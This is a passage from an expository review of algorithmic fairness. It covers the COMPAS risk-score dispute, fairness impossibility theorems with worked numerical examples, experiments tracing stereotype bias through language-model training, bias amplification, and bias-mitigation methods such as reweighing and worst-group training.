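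The tests on real data are harder to interpret. One used 1,000 loan applicants in Germany, where earlier research had suggested a bias against younger people. No record shows which decisions were wrong, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 620 applicants over 25 and treated its predictions as correct. They used it to label 40 trusted applicants, half of them young. Among 340 others, 96 had labels that differed from the model's predictions, and DUTI found these more reliably than three competing methods. But half of the 340 were older applicants, and some of the 96 differences were presumably ordinary mistakes by the model.

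A second test used American data on who earns at least $50,000 a year, with a model trained on men as the standard. By that standard, the labels of 218 out of 1,000 people counted as "bugs". If a woman earned $40,000 and the model predicted that a man with her education and job would earn at least $50,000, her label was a bug even though it was true. DUTI can find departures from a standard that people have chosen, but it can't determine whether men's outcomes are the right standard for women, or whether the label should record the world as it is.

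### What the teacher needs

The results above depend on three assumptions, and developers can rarely make all of them.

- *The teacher knows the target.* At Hogwarts it was an education score above 0.5. A bank that wants a fair loan model must first decide what that means.
- *The teacher knows the learner.* Ridge regression has one penalty to guess. With a large neural network, developers mostly find out what a data set teaches by training on it.
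- *The teacher controls the data.* No bank has repayment records for people it refused, and nobody can read, let alone choose, every sentence used in pretraining.

Zhu and colleagues describe a fallback for teachers who know nothing about the learner. The teacher can supply some data, measure how good the resulting model is, and adjust. Developers already do roughly this, but it requires a measure of success, and two reasonable measures of fairness may conflict.

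### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Race is not one of its inputs, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had marked 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of the white ones as high-risk, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. Among those who did reoffend, they report that it had marked 28.0 per cent of the Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of the white ones as low-risk.

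Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for everyone, because about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended in each group. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that other critics objected both that ProPublica had used the wrong base rate and that looking only at false alarms ignores the reoffenders a tool misses. ProPublica's figures cover both kinds of mistake, which weakens the second objection.

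Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' findings using data on 6,150 of the defendants. In her data, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. She proved that when base rates differ, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

Courts have reason to want both kinds of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if the same score meant a higher risk for one group than for the other, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to race. If error rates are unequal, people in one group who would never have reoffended are punished more than those in the other. Chouldechova shows how to calculate the difference. If every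 high-risk defendant gets a sentence 12 months longer than a low-risk one, then among people who don't reoffend, Black defendants serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)).

Criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high score. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, they still had 1.72 times the odds. The effect of a false alarm also depends on how the score is used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a false alarm there may benefit the defendant.

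### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Chouldechova's proof needs four quantities, each of which can differ between groups:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people marked high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool marks low-risk.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool marks high-risk.

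They are related by

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a share *p* of a group reoffends and the tool misses a share FNR of those people, it correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, gives the share of the group flagged wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (*p*), their false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

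Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders marked high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders marked high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, four in five people who get the label reoffend, and the tool labels the same share of reoffenders. But among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get the label as those in group B.

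If the tool lowered group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and kept the PPV at 0.8, it would flag 125 people in group A, 100 of them correctly, and miss the other 400 reoffenders. Chouldechova did the equivalent calculation for COMPAS and found that it would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20 per cent instead is impossible at this PPV, because even if the tool caught all 200 reoffenders in group B, it would produce only 50 false positives, a rate of 6.25 per cent.

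The remaining choice is to give up equal PPV. If the tool marks 20 per cent of non-reoffenders and 80 per cent of reoffenders as high-risk in both groups, it correctly flags 160 people in group B and wrongly flags another 160. A high-risk label is then right 80 per cent of the time for group A and 50 per cent for group B. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPV may be the best option in some cases, and a court could produce this by using a different threshold for each group.

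Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem about three conditions on scores that are probabilities. *Calibration within groups* means that, for example, 70 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend. The two *balance* conditions are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

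The proof is short, and the same two groups will do to illustrate it. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of reoffenders. By the balance conditions, these are the same in both groups, so

500*x* + 500*y* = 500 and 800*x* + 200*y* = 200.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every non-reoffender has a score of 0 and every reoffender has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

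This argument holds however the scores were produced. No choice of training data, features or objective can avoid it, and it applies equally to judges who estimate risk in their heads. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that several definitions of fairness conflict.

Smola and Smola also cover a third kind of fairness, which requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups, so that any threshold selects the same share of each group. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three kinds. Chouldechova considers equal selection hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to jobs and university places, where laws sometimes require it.

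### How much a small tolerance buys

Few people would object to a difference of half a percentage point, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying all three conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Their result does not specify how far from equal base rates or perfect prediction a given tolerance allows. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this in *The Possibility of Fairness*.

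They obtained a neat formula for an easier version of the problem, with overall accuracy in place of PPV. Let the base rates differ by *d*, and allow each measure to differ between groups by up to *t*. The share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that remain possible is

4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*².

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this is 75 per cent when the base-rate gap is 20 points and 100 per cent when it is 10 points. For PPV, they had to count solutions by computer, and with the same tolerance they found many when the gap was below 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50 per cent.

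Even groups A and B, whose base rates differ by 30 points, can come within this tolerance. A slightly more accurate and more cautious tool could flag 360 reoffenders and 40 others in group A, and 150 reoffenders and 25 others in group B. The PPVs would be 90 and 86 per cent, the false negative rates 28 and 25 per cent, and the false positive rates 8 and 3 per cent. All three differences are below 5 points. However, the tool would miss 190 reoffenders in total, up from 140.

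Whether this counts as fair depends on how one measures the gap between the groups. A non-reoffender in group A is still about two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. ProPublica made the same kind of complaint about COMPAS, that one group's false-alarm rate was nearly twice the other's. When the rates are low, a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large ratio between them. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio between two groups' risks for its impossibility results, although the difference is the more common measure.

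Bell and colleagues also looked for approximate fairness in five real data sets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. They combined different outcomes with different groupings, such as sex or race, to make 32 cases. In each case, they used a computer to search for a list of people that met all three criteria within a small margin, with 30 per cent of the people on it selected wrongly. The search found a list of at least one length in all but three cases. The size of the base-rate gap was not the only factor. The search succeeded for long commutes by race in New York, where the gap was almost 21 points and the base rates were around half. It failed for a German exam in Ukraine, where the gap between rural and urban pupils was 18 points but the outcome was rare.

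However, the computer had everyone's true outcome when it made the lists. A lender has to work from income and debts, and may be unable to tell the fair list from thousands of unfair ones until the loans fall due. Bell and colleagues accept that they have shown only that such selections exist, and that finding a model to make them is a further problem. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, go further by adjusting a trained model's outputs, and report improvements on three conflicting criteria at once with little loss of performance.

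### The price of what remains

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness is left to distribute when perfect fairness is impossible. They assume that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For yes-or-no outcomes, they then prove that

total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group share.

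The left side adds up the miscalibration between groups and the imbalances in average scores, each weighted by the number of people it affects. The difference in group share is a group's share of the reoffenders minus its share of the non-reoffenders. In the example, group A makes up 71 per cent of reoffenders and 38 per cent of non-reoffenders, so the difference is 0.33. Developers can't change this difference, but halving the squared error would halve the total.

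On this account, greater accuracy reduces total unfairness, and the trade-off people often describe between fairness and accuracy arises only with particular kinds of unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin tried existing fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind tended to increase another. In one experiment, they increasingly penalised a model for giving reoffenders in the two groups different average scores. That difference shrank, but miscalibration grew, and total unfairness also grew because the model had become less accurate.

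Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that the total has a weakness as a measure. It is a net figure, so an injustice to one group can cancel out an injustice to the other. A regulator who wanted to protect everyone would have to look at the separate terms.

Smola and Smola quantify the conflict between equal selection and equal errors. For a yes-or-no decision, they add the difference between the groups' selection rates to the larger of the differences in their error rates. This sum must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the tool's usefulness. They measure usefulness as the share of reoffenders the tool flags minus the share of non-reoffenders it flags. A tool that flags 80 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of non-reoffenders has a usefulness of 0.6. With a base-rate gap of 30 points, the two kinds of unfairness must add up to at least 18 points.

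This also limits a more ambitious version of deleting race from the data. Some researchers try to transform all the features so that they no longer carry information about the group, hoping that any model trained on them will be fair. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, features that guarantee both equal selection and equal errors can't help predict the outcome at all.

The theorem their paper is named after is that passing any finite list of fairness tests can't certify a model as fair. As long as two groups' data differ, another test exists that would detect the difference, even when base rates are equal. But the theorem counts any comparison of averages between the groups as a test, and most such comparisons have no moral importance. For example, two groups might differ only in how many applicants prefer to be phoned in the evening. The theorem is a good reason to distrust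 a fairness certificate that doesn't specify in what respect the model is fair, but it gives little reason to think that every model is unfair in a way that matters.

The conflict may also be less severe when outcomes are amounts. Elzayn and Goldin give an example where outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model knows only which half each person is in, so it predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90 per cent of the upper half and 10 per cent of the lower, but within each half, membership is unrelated to the outcome. Under these conditions, which real data will seldom meet, people given the same prediction have the same average outcome in either group, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction, even though the groups' averages differ and the predictions are imperfect.

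### What the theorems take as given

The theorems start from a table of people, groups and outcomes, and assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. But COMPAS researchers see only arrests, so they don't know who reoffended. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures that the police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so without being caught.

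Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 20 per cent. Anyone who applies Chouldechova's formula to the records will conclude that unequal errors are unavoidable, even though the true base rates are equal and the gap comes from policing. No one can detect this from the mathematics without finding out how the police made their arrests.

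A theorem also can't establish which criterion developers should use. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Smola and Smola suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection in hiring, but that is a moral judgement about courts and jobs. The impossibility results therefore don't refute the moral claim in Bhargava's proposal. If developers can't have every kind of fairness, they have to decide which kind to give up, and the people affected can fairly ask them why.

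They can also ask whether the developers gave up more predictive power than they had to. Smola and Smola tested three methods for learning fair features on the COMPAS data and two sets of income data. Most of the resulting models had much less predictive power than the theorem allows for the amount of unfairness that remained.

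## Experiments on when bias enters during training

Developers make choices at every stage of training, and no theorem identifies the stage at which a bias enters. That stage affects whether the company that pretrained the model or a firm that fine-tuned it later could have prevented the bias. Researchers can look for it by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers save and publish during training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*.

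Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models whose training text is also public. Yahia and colleagues followed the three OLMo 2 models, which have 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from the start of pretraining to the finished chatbot.

### How to score a stereotype

A model early in pretraining can't answer questions, but it does assign a probability to any sentence. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) introduced a test that relies on this. A typical pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". For each sentence, Yahia and colleagues calculate

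log P(sentence) / length of the sentence in bytes,

where dividing by length stops long sentences from losing automatically. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher value. They used a revised version with 1,677 pairs. They also used *StereoSet* (2020), which works in much the same way but adds a nonsensical option, such as "The chess player was fox", to check that the model has learned some English.

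Changes in a bias score during training are easier to interpret than its distance from 50 per cent, which is supposed to be neutral. In Yahia and colleagues' tables, the smallest OLMo 2 model scores 57 per cent on gender and 21 per cent on religion before any training. An untrained model has not learned any stereotypes. It gives every piece of a word roughly the same probability, so its score mostly depends on how many pieces each sentence breaks into. The religion score roughly doubles to 43 per cent by the end of pretraining. Without the starting score, 43 per cent would look like a mild bias against stereotypes.

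A low bias score can also be a sign of a weak model. On *StereoSet*, models that were better at language made more stereotyped choices. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports slightly lower bias scores in languages with less training text, but this is hardly evidence that models treat speakers of those languages more fairly.

### The first seven per cent

The smallest OLMo 2 model starts pretraining with an overall *CrowS-Pairs* score of 46 per cent. The score reaches 55 per cent by step 10,000 and 58 per cent by step 130,000, and is 60 per cent when pretraining ends after 1.9 million steps. Yahia and colleagues define the time when the model acquires bias as the period of steepest rise, which is the first 6.82 per cent of pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of the rise comes in the first 0.5 per cent. Post-training barely changes the overall score, which is still 60 per cent in the finished chatbot.

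Those 130,000 steps are "early" only in a relative sense, because they cover about 270 billion words and pieces of words, almost as much text as a Pythia model is trained on in total.

The bias score rises along with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage from a story. Across the pretraining checkpoints, the correlation between the two is 0.90. Yahia and colleagues suspect that stereotypes are simply some of the many word patterns a model must learn to predict text. To test this, they measured how strongly the training text links two words, *u* and *v*, using *pointwise mutual information*:

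PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*))].

Here P(*u*, *v*) is how often *u* and *v* occur within 40 words of each other. A PMI of 0 means they occur together as often as chance would predict, and each additional point means they do so twice as often. One test item describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. If "lazy" occurred near "Italy" four times as often as chance predicts and "diligent" twice as often, the PMIs would be 2 and 1, a difference of 1 in favour of the stereotype.

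At the start of training, these differences had no relation to the model's choices. From step 2,000 onwards, the smallest OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size tended to favour the stereotype more on items where the training text did. This held after Yahia and colleagues adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. The correlation is good evidence that the choice of text shapes a model's bias, but they did not remove text, such as the sentences about lazy Italians, and retrain the model. Experiments that do alter the text, for instance by counterfactual data augmentation, test the causal claim more directly.

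### Ten seeds and 25 recipes

Some differences between models come from chance. Before training starts, a *random seed* sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. The models' overall *CrowS-Pairs* scores ranged from 49 to 53 per cent, but their scores on physical appearance ranged from 46 to 65 per cent. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had reported that five copies of BERT, an older language model, also differed more in their scores for particular groups than in their overall scores.

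The 19-point gap is less alarming than it seems, because *CrowS-Pairs* has only 72 pairs about appearance and the most and least biased models were just 14 pairs apart. If ten models chose at random on every pair, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The result shows that a bias score from one training run can mislead, but not that some seeds make a model generally more prejudiced about looks. Developers also can't fix bias by choosing a seed that scores well, because the seed that came closest to 50 per cent on *CrowS-Pairs* was not the one that came closest on *StereoSet*.

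Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models that differed in their pretraining text. All 25 scored above 50 per cent on both tests, and the effects of changing the recipe were messy:

- Leaving out text from Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions.
- Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the *CrowS-Pairs* score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.
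- A mixture of two collections, in a ratio of three to one, produced a higher *StereoSet* score than either collection did alone.

This comparison included only one training run for each recipe, and the seed alone could move the Pythia models' overall scores by up to four points, so many of these effects may be noise. One effect is probably too large to be noise. A model trained on only the 3 per cent of a collection that a filter rated most educational scored 52 per cent on *CrowS-Pairs*, compared with 59 per cent for a model trained on the unfiltered collection. On *StereoSet* the drop was only two points. The choice of text can therefore lower a bias score noticeably, even when the text is filtered for educational value rather than for bias.

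### Moving internal states between models

A chatbot could have the same bias score as the model it came from but arrive at it differently. To find out, Yahia and colleagues used *activation patching*, which has three steps. They first run the model normally on a test item, such as the one about Italy. Then they add random noise to the model's representation of "Italy", which makes the country harder to identify. Finally they repeat the noisy run but put back one internal state from the normal run, at one word and one layer of the network. If the preference for the stereotype returns, that state was helping to produce it. The share that returns is

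(restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy).

On the gender items, adding noise reduced the smallest OLMo 2 model's preference for the stereotype, measured as a difference in log-probability, from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the first-layer state at the group word reversed 70 per cent of that reduction.

They then transplanted states between versions of the same model from before and after post-training, in both directions. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the transplanted states worked about as well as the model's own. At the first layer, the share that returned never differed by more than 0.024. Post-training changed the strength of some preferences, but not in a consistent direction. Stereotyping of professions grew by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2, although the Llama change could be due to chance.

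Yahia and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Post-training had hardly altered these models' parameters, so it isn't surprising that the models represent a group word in nearly the same way before and after it. The noise also left 60 per cent of OLMo 2's gender preference in place. Either it didn't hide the group well enough, or much of the preference doesn't depend on the group. A model might, for instance, give "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" after the name of any country. The study also covers only ordinary post-training, and a developer who used post-training specifically to reduce stereotyping might get a different result.

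The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and those in the patching experiments have at most 1.5 billion. A bigger model with more intensive post-training might change more.

More importantly, *CrowS-Pairs* compares the probabilities of two ready-made sentences, whereas people ask chatbots to do things like write a reference or choose between job applicants. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models tended to pick the same letter whatever the question was, which pushed their bias scores towards zero. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined stories about workers written by a newer OLMo model. Post-training tripled the odds that the worker was a woman, although occupational stereotypes persisted. An unchanged *CrowS-Pairs*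 score therefore does not rule out a large change in what a model writes.

### Swapping the lessons

Another way to compare pretraining with fine-tuning is to take two models and swap their fine-tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method, which they call *cross-tuning*, to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, someone showing the framing effect might prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. Only a few of the 32 biases they studied, such as stereotyping, concern social groups, so the results apply to social bias mainly by analogy.

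Itzhak and colleagues used two models, OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 2, and T5-11B. OLMo's usual fine-tuning data consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's is a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset, with three seeds for every combination, and computed 32 bias scores for each resulting model. If fine-tuning data mattered most, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining mattered most, models with the same pretraining should.

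Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well items fit into groups, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no real grouping, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.104. Sorting them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and sorting them at random scored 0.014. The ranking is clear, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping, so much of the variation has some other cause.

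*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, which runs from −1 to 1, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before fine-tuning, which complicates the idea that pretraining plants the bias. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most models kept the sign of the pretrained model they came from, even when they were fine-tuned on the other model's data. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, but the pretrained model mostly determined its direction. A company that tested for this bias only before fine-tuning would have found almost none.

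"Origin" also covers more than pretraining text here, because OLMo and T5 have different architectures and therefore different inductive biases. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters, which may have limited how much it could change the models. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

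### When a model exaggerates its data

Training text explains much of a model's bias, but a model can also be more skewed than its data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed this with software that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women made up about 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84 per cent in the model's labels for new photographs. Men made up 88 per cent of the people "tuning" in the training photographs, and the model labelled everyone doing it as a man. Across all the activities, the imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points.

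A model can enlarge an imbalance in its training data when it has to give a single best guess for each picture. Suppose 67 of 100 cooks are women, and the cook's sex is obvious in half of the pictures and impossible to see in the other half. On the unclear pictures, a model makes the fewest errors by always guessing "woman", which is right about two times out of three. It will then label about 84 of the 100 cooks as women, the same figure that Zhao and colleagues found.

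Zhao and colleagues cut the amplification by 40 to 48 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the labels for a whole batch of photographs to keep roughly the proportions of the training data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found a simpler remedy for one of the two data sets Zhao and colleagues used, which consists of photographs of everyday objects. The model labelled 75.6 per cent of the people in these photographs as men, when the true figure was 71.2 per cent. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for labelling someone a man until the totals matched, and the average amplification fell from 4 percentage points to 0.1.

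They also found faults in the 2017 measure. It counted ovens as associated with men because 56 per cent of the people pictured with ovens were men. But men were so common in the data set that this share was lower than expected, so ovens were associated with women. The measure also didn't distinguish between predicting "keyboard" when shown a man and predicting "man" when shown a keyboard. The model was doing the second, so a developer who tried to improve its recognition of keyboards would have been working on the wrong problem.

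Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* so that they could fully control the bias. They turned some pictures into photographic negatives and treated negatives and normal pictures as two groups. In one experiment, negatives made up 20 per cent of one class and 80 per cent of the other, so whether a picture was a negative was a useful but unreliable clue to its class.

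Hall and colleagues found that, with identical data, the amount of amplification depended on how they built and trained the model. It was high in networks with little capacity, lower at medium capacity and higher again at large capacity. It was also much stronger early in training. The researchers think the model first learns whatever is easiest to see, which here was whether a picture was a negative. When they swapped the roles, so that the model had to recognise negatives and the content of the picture defined the group, the early model understated the bias in the data. This suggests that the risk of amplification is greatest when group membership is easier to see than what the developer wants to predict. For example, a person's sex is often easier to see in a photograph than their occupation.

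Developers can use this when they tune a model, but to minimise amplification, Hall and colleagues needed a penalty on large parameters, like the one in ridge regression, almost three times as strong as the penalty that gave the highest accuracy. Choosing the setting also requires data on who belongs to which group. The experiment used photographic negatives, which have no social history, so it explains a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is for real people.

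*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) finds mathematically that longer training increases bias amplification in models that are large relative to their data and reduces it in small ones. In image generators, bias also depends on settings used after training. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept a trained generator fixed and changed only the procedure that turns random noise into a picture. Some settings made its output more biased and others less.

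Roos and colleagues also warn that researchers can mistake other effects for amplification. An earlier study compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, with its training data. Much of the apparent amplification arose because the training captions were more detailed than the short test prompts, but some remained after the researchers accounted for this.

### What compression costs, and to whom

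Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. *Pruning*, for example, sets the least important parameters to zero. In 2019 and 2020, Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that pruned image classifiers could keep nearly all their overall accuracy while getting much worse at rare kinds of picture. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men.

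An overall score can hide such damage, as with the minority applicants in the loan example. If a group appears in 2 per cent of the pictures and accuracy on that group falls from 80 to 50 per cent, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points.

The training data are the same before and after pruning, so they can't fully explain the extra errors, although the group's rarity in the data helps explain why its errors increase most. Reduced capacity may explain the extra errors, since Hall and colleagues found that low-capacity networks relied more on group membership, an easy clue, and pruning also reduces a network's capacity. But they trained small networks from scratch, which is not the same as pruning a large one.

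### Was it a data problem?

The 2020 argument about the blurred photograph of Barack Obama was about this question. Yann LeCun blamed the pictures used in pretraining. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased data sets. LeCun answered that he hadn't meant to do that and was talking about one particular tool, in which the bias clearly came from the data.

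The experiments support part of what LeCun said. Language models pick up stereotypes that match the word patterns in their training text, and filtering the text can change their scores. His prediction about training on pictures from Senegal is plausible too.

But even his narrower claim leaves out the designers' choice to return a single face. Many different faces fit the same blurred photograph. A tool that returns one likely face can turn a white majority in its data into an almost entirely white output, just as the best guess turned 67 per cent of cooks into 84. A tool that returned several possible faces might have shown the user that the answer was uncertain. Different training pictures would only have changed whose faces the tool got wrong.

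*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more generally that cleaner data are valuable but unlikely to be enough, because models exaggerate biases and also acquire new ones. Its example of a new bias is language models' preference for text written by language models, which it considers unlikely to come from the training data. The experiments on amplification are better evidence in the dispute between LeCun and Gebru, because this preference isn't a bias between social groups. In those experiments, researchers kept the data the same and changed the bias by altering a threshold, the size of the network or the length of training.

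Gebru's objection also covered harms that no training experiment measures, such as those from building a tool that nobody should use. On whether bias comes only from the data, the evidence supports her view that it does not. It also suggests some quicker changes for developers to try first, since moving a threshold takes minutes and pretraining a model again can take months.

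## Experiments that change the training data or objective

A model that predicts from a table of records may take only minutes to train, so researchers can change how it learns, retrain it and measure the effect on bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) sorts methods for reducing bias by whether they alter the data before training, alter the training objective, or adjust the outputs of a finished model.

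### Giving some examples more weight

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, changes only how much each example counts in training:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it is in the data. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 applicants and hired 300 of the 600 in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B. Group A makes up 0.6 of the applicants, 0.4 of all applicants were hired, and 0.3 were hired members of group A. The weight for hired members of group A is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8.

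| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Group A, rejected | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Group B, hired | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Group B, rejected | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

The employer hired 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 40 per cent for both groups. Training multiplies each applicant's squared error by that applicant's weight, so a mistake about a hired member of group B counts twice as much as the same mistake about a hired member of group A.

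This balances the data, but a model trained on it may still recommend the groups at different rates. Suppose everyone the employer hired had a degree, and so did 100 of the rejected members of group A. A model given only degrees learns that 80 per cent of graduates get hired. With the weights, the figure is 77 per cent. Either way, the model recommends all the graduates and nobody else, which is 67 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B.

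A perfect fairness score for reweighed data is therefore weak evidence about the model. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports perfect scores for reweighing on three widely used data sets, as the formula guarantees. In the same benchmark, a more drastic method that rewrites the data to hide group membership often removed every positive label from the COMPAS data and from a set of income data. In a set of German credit data, it made every label positive. The groups were then perfectly equal because everyone had the same label.

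*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests trained models using artificial records that imitate real ones to protect privacy. Of three methods that alter the data, reweighing narrowed the differences between groups most reliably. All three reduced predictive performance somewhat. The city of Amsterdam has also tried reweighing on a model for checking welfare applications.

### Changing what training rewards

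A *fairness constraint* leaves the data alone and restricts which rules training may choose. To keep error rates similar, for example, a developer can require that

|P(selected | group A, *y*) − P(selected | group B, *y*)| ≤ *r*

both for people whose true outcome *y* is 1 and for people whose outcome is 0. If *r* is 0.05, a lender's model may approve 80 per cent of the reliable borrowers in one group and 75 per cent in the other, but no fewer. Training then looks for the most accurate rule that satisfies the requirement.

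*Worst-group training* replaces the objective itself. Ordinary training minimises the total error over everybody, whereas worst-group training looks for the rule *f* with the smallest

max over groups *g* of L*g*(*f*),

where L*g*(*f*) is the average error in group *g*. For the lender with 950 majority and 50 minority applicants, ordinary training preferred errors of 0.1 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority to an error of 0.2 for everybody. Worst-group training prefers 0.2 for everybody, since the worst error is then lower.

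Worst-group training can also nearly double the majority's error for a very small gain to the minority. For example, it favors errors of 0.19 for both groups over errors of 0.1 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority.

The effect of worst-group training depends heavily on how developers define the groups. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) uses several kinds of worst-group training to fine-tune BERT and similar language models, and reports large reductions in bias with little loss of performance. But it groups sentences by the kind of language they contain, so a sentence with gendered language belongs to the gender group and one with religious terms belongs to the religion group. An objective that compares these groups would stop a model from neglecting religious sentences in favour of gendered ones. It doesn't compare sentences about women with sentences about men, so it is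 not obvious why it should reduce stereotypes about either.

### Comparing retraining with a change of threshold

Researchers have published hundreds of methods like these, usually with results showing that they beat a much simpler approach. That approach is to train the most accurate model possible and then give each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models to check whether the newer methods are better.

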